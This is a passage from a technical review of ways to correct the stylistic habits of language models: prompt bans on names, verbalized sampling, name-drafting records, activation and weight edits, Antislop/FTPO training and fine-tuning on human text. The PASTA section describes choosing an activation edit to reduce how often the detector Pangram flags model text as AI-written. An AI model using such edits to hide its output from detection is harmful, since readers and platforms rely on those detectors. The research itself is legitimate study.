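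The last row of the table compares how often the answers use common words such as "the" and "of", whose frequency depends more on style than on subject. Creative priming changed these frequencies least, and Albalak and colleagues conclude that its answers differ more in content than in style. That conclusion is harder to accept because the share of answers with lists fell from 43% to 8%, the average sentence became 62% longer, and headings almost disappeared. The guidance added to the prompt was enough to cause these changes. The answering model's weights stayed the same, so its KL divergence from the starting model was zero when both were given the same prompt.

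## Correcting style after training

Creative priming changed Qwen3-8B's style through the prompt alone, and the simplest ways to correct a trained model's style also change only the prompt. More involved methods change the model's weights, its activations, or how a program picks its words.

### Instructions and bans

An instruction that names a stylistic habit precisely can reduce it considerably. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines the "not X but Y" construction, a form of what classical rhetoric calls epanorthosis, or self-correction. In a test in Italian, a one-line instruction reduced its use by between half and nearly three quarters. OpenAI's stopgap instruction against goblins was also specific.

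Vaguer instructions are less reliable. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and tested ways to stop the same names from recurring. They measured repetition as the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If cᵢ of the N characters have name i, this is

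sum of cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

If 100 names include 20 Elaras, 10 Eliases and 70 names used once each, the chance that two picked at random match is (380 + 90)/9,900, or 4.7%. The 20 models averaged 7.3% without any instruction. Telling them to avoid clichéd names did not help, and repetition rose in 13 of the models.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues then gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Repetition of the listed names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but repetition of other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The researchers call this a balloon effect and write that the new names are just as concentrated as the old ones. Their averages show a milder effect, with total repetition falling from 7.3% to 1.6%.

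The ban also made the names less natural. The share of English names that appear in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%, and the equivalent share in German fell from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 70B rarely named its characters before the ban. With the ban, it named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its repetition rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

### Verbalized sampling

Variety is hard to request because it is a property of a set of answers, and the model writes one answer at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) lists several prompts meant to correct this. One includes the fact that the model picked the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, followed by a request for the target frequencies.

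In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five responses in one reply, each with a probability, and tell it to sample from the full distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. A person or program then picks one. The researchers' explanation starts from typicality bias. If training has made the most typical reply dominate, a model asked for one coffee joke gives the most typical one. The most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes, which may resemble the range in the pretraining text. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus (KL divergence 0.12).

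On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as ordinary prompts. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model kept about two thirds of the base model's variety in poems with this method, and less than a quarter with ordinary prompts.

Much of the gain from verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, which were rated 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found verbalized sampling no better overall than asking for many answers. On simple questions, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

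The basic method lowered writing quality, especially in smaller models, which also gained less variety than larger ones. More elaborate versions, in which the model reasons before answering or answers over several turns, improved quality in larger models.

A model's stories can vary more in content without a change in phrasing. Given the opening "Without a goodbye" and ordinary prompts, a model wrote three stories about a woman named Elara who disappears. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses. But the DJ story uses a "not X, but Y" construction: "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence".

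### Drafting and checking names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined verbalized sampling with a record of the names a model has already used:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters' names.
2. It proposes five sets of names, each with a probability.
3. A program scores each name by its share of characters in the model's earlier stories or in the current run, whichever is higher.
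4. The program picks the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. If there is none, it takes the set with the lowest total.
5. It inserts the names and updates the record.

| Strategy | Chance that two characters share a name | English names found in birth records |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Drafting without the record | 0.8% | 43% |
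| Drafting with the record | 0.4% | 44% |

The full method cut repetition by 95%, compared with 89% for drafting without the record. The record matters most for choices a model keeps repeating. In a run of 209 stories written without it, one Qwen model named 9–12% of characters Elara, which remained the most common name throughout. The name disappeared when the record was used.

The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. It also reuses names less than human authors do, so it overshoots if the aim is to match human fiction. Three readers, one of them the first author, compared stories without knowing which method had produced them. In 12 pairs comparing the method with ordinary prompts, they found its names more natural in six, less natural in two and about the same in four. The sample is too small to show a real preference.

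### Removing a style direction

A tuned model's manner seems to correspond partly to a direction in its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* introduces PASTA, a method that finds this direction and removes it while the model writes. The researchers took 25 human-written openings and recorded the activations of a base model and its tuned version as each continued them. At every layer, they subtracted the base model's average from the tuned model's and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. PASTA then replaces each activation x with

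x − α × (x·v) × v

At α = 1, this removes the component of x along v. The researchers tried the direction from each layer and kept the one that made the AI detector Pangram flag the fewest texts.

Before the edit, Pangram flagged almost all of the tuned models' texts. The edit lowered that share by 73–98 percentage points in seven of the 11 models, but by only about six points in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Edits using random directions, which the researchers tested in four models, lowered it by at most 1.6 points, so arbitrary disturbance of the model does not explain the effect. Three detectors that were not used to choose the direction also flagged fewer texts from most models, though the reductions were usually smaller.

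The edited models used less Markdown-like structure and fewer polished phrases, but they sometimes lost detail or coherence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their texts 0.76 points lower for fluency and 0.74 lower for relevance than the unedited models' texts. The base models' texts scored 1.69 and 2.82 points lower, respectively. These averages may understate the loss of quality, because the edit barely changed two of the five models, Tülu and OLMo. A weaker edit is a reasonable compromise, since α = 0.25 already lowered detection considerably.

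Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, make a similar change permanent. They run 10,000 instructions through a model with and without a system prompt that asks for a style, such as poetic or concise. The average difference in activations gives a direction r. They then edit every weight matrix W that writes to the activations:

new W = W ± α × r × rᵀ × W

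The plus sign strengthens the style and the minus sign weakens it. Because the edit is in the weights, it adds no computation when the model runs.

The main tests added a style instead of removing one. The table shows averages over eight styles for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Answers in the requested style | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| DPO | 82% | 7.71 |
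| Weight edit | 95% | 7.13 |

In Xu and Sheng's averages, answers written with a system prompt matched the requested style more closely than answers written with the edit, although the paper claims the opposite. The edit did better when they combined two styles, scoring 95% for pessimistic and poetic writing, compared with 75% for a system prompt on mixed styles. The edit is also sensitive to the value of α, which worked best between 1.1 and 1.4. At α = 1.0, quality fell to 5.23 and the share of answers in the requested style fell to 45%.

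### Training against overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) list and target individual words and phrases that a model uses far more often than people do. For example, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human text.

The simplest way to block a word is to forbid its first token, but other words may share that token. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", the ban also blocks every other word that begins with the token "cat". With 8,000 banned patterns, this method reduced Gemma's writing-quality score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100.

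When a whole banned phrase has appeared, Paech and colleagues' sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. A moderate setting still allows "tapestry" in an essay about tapestry, where no other word fits. At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase without lowering quality, but the repeated backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000.

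To avoid that delay, they use the sampler's corrections to train the model, with a method called final-token preference optimization (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a banned phrase, as in "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". For each alternative, the loss includes

w × log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

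where Δ is the alternative's score minus the rejected token's, and m is the lead that training aims for. The weight w is 1 while the alternative is behind, then shrinks to zero as its lead reaches m. With m = 2, the push stops once the alternative is about 7.4 times as probable as "Elara". DPO's push, by contrast, never reaches zero. Two further terms penalise changes in the tokens' scores, lightly for the chosen and rejected tokens and more strictly for the rest of the vocabulary.

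The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma, using the same training examples for both.

| | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Variety of words (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

GPT-5 judged the quality. FTPO was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to become repetitive during training. The researchers therefore trained only its output layer, which removed 66% of the phrases.

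The removal rates cover only phrases on the list. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a Gemma model trained with FTPO and found that new favourite names became more common as the banned ones declined. The model also used stock openings about half as often in its English stories, but its most common Spanish opening appeared as often as before.

### Fine-tuning on human text

A developer can also train a model on human text until its output has similar frequencies, which avoids the need to list every bad habit. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives a theoretical reason to expect ordinary SFT to do this with enough data. Let C be the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. Then

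|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

If the KL divergence is 0.01 and people's answers match each other 30% of the time, the model's answers must match each other between 20% and 40% of the time. In the paper's survey experiments, about 3,000 human answers were enough, but smaller datasets could make the mismatch between the model and people worse. One model's answers initially matched each other about as often as people's did, but early in training they matched 2.2 times as often as people's.

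The guarantee is much weaker for prose because the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 1.5 over 150 tokens, which pushes the bound above 1 and makes it uninformative. The experiments covered multiple-choice answers and programs, so they do not show how much text is needed to correct a writing style.

Rosmine's *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, from May 2026, reports that the output of models trained on prose with SFT doesn't match the training text. Rosmine, a pseudonymous developer, trained Qwen3 chat models on 185,000 cleaned web documents. Other models wrote a prompt for each document, usually with an outline of its content. At a temperature of 0.7, 53% of the SFT model's texts had three consecutive sentences that began with the same word, compared with 17% of human texts. Raising the temperature to 1.0 fixed this,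 but 36% of the texts then contained stray non-English characters.

Rosmine's alternative, Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT), trains the model to match the distribution of the human texts as a whole. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter models. For each measure, the SFT column gives the best result from any SFT setting, which makes the comparison harder for DFT.

| | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
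| Distance from human text (MMD²) | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Comparisons with human text won, according to an AI judge | 25% | 40% |
| Difference in word frequencies | 0.0039 | 0.0036 |

The AI judge would choose the model's text half the time if it were as good as the human text. Repeated sentence openings appeared in 19% of the model's texts, close to the human level, but 8% still contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of human texts. The model's texts also shared fewer word sequences with the human originals than the SFT model's did, which Rosmine attributes to the SFT model's overuse of common phrases.

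These results are promising, but Rosmine keeps the algorithm secret and offers it as a service, so other researchers cannot reproduce the training or tell which part of it helps. The tests also cover only web articles.

To match human text, a model has to keep some of each habit, because people also write "not X but Y". In the Italian test, Boggia trained a small set of added weights with SFT, which removed the construction almost entirely. Scaling down the effect of those weights raised the rate to the human level.

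### When one habit fades

Removing em dashes, the best-known sign of AI writing, can leave many other signs in place. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. The counts come from Graphite, a marketing firm that has made the data available to download. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people and made "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often.

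Habits also change between versions of a model. Druck found about 3,700 overused words and phrases in Astra's writing, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the two models shared only 45% of the combined list. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

These counts show that other habits remain after one fades, but not that removing one causes another. Druck does not establish whether OpenAI deliberately reduced em dashes. Overall word frequencies give a broader picture than any single habit. Claude Opus 5's are closer to those of human writing than Claude Opus 4's were, while Astra's are further from them than GPT-4.1's.

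Boggia's preprint seems to contradict the finding about corrective phrases. It compares English texts by three Claude models with human texts in seven genres. In speeches, the models used "not X but Y" constructions 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the models used these constructions less often than people did (1.3 compared with 8.2). The other five genres, including journalism, showed no significant difference. Neither of the two significant differences would remain significant after a correction for testing seven genres.

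Counting methods may explain much of the disagreement. In a check on Italian text, 82% of the constructions that Boggia's program found in model writing were real corrections, compared with 17% in human writing. If the English counts contain similar errors, the models' rate in speeches is about 11 times the human rate instead of 2.2 times, and most of the gap in informal answers disappears. Druck also studied different models and counted different phrases, including "rather than", which often makes an ordinary comparison.
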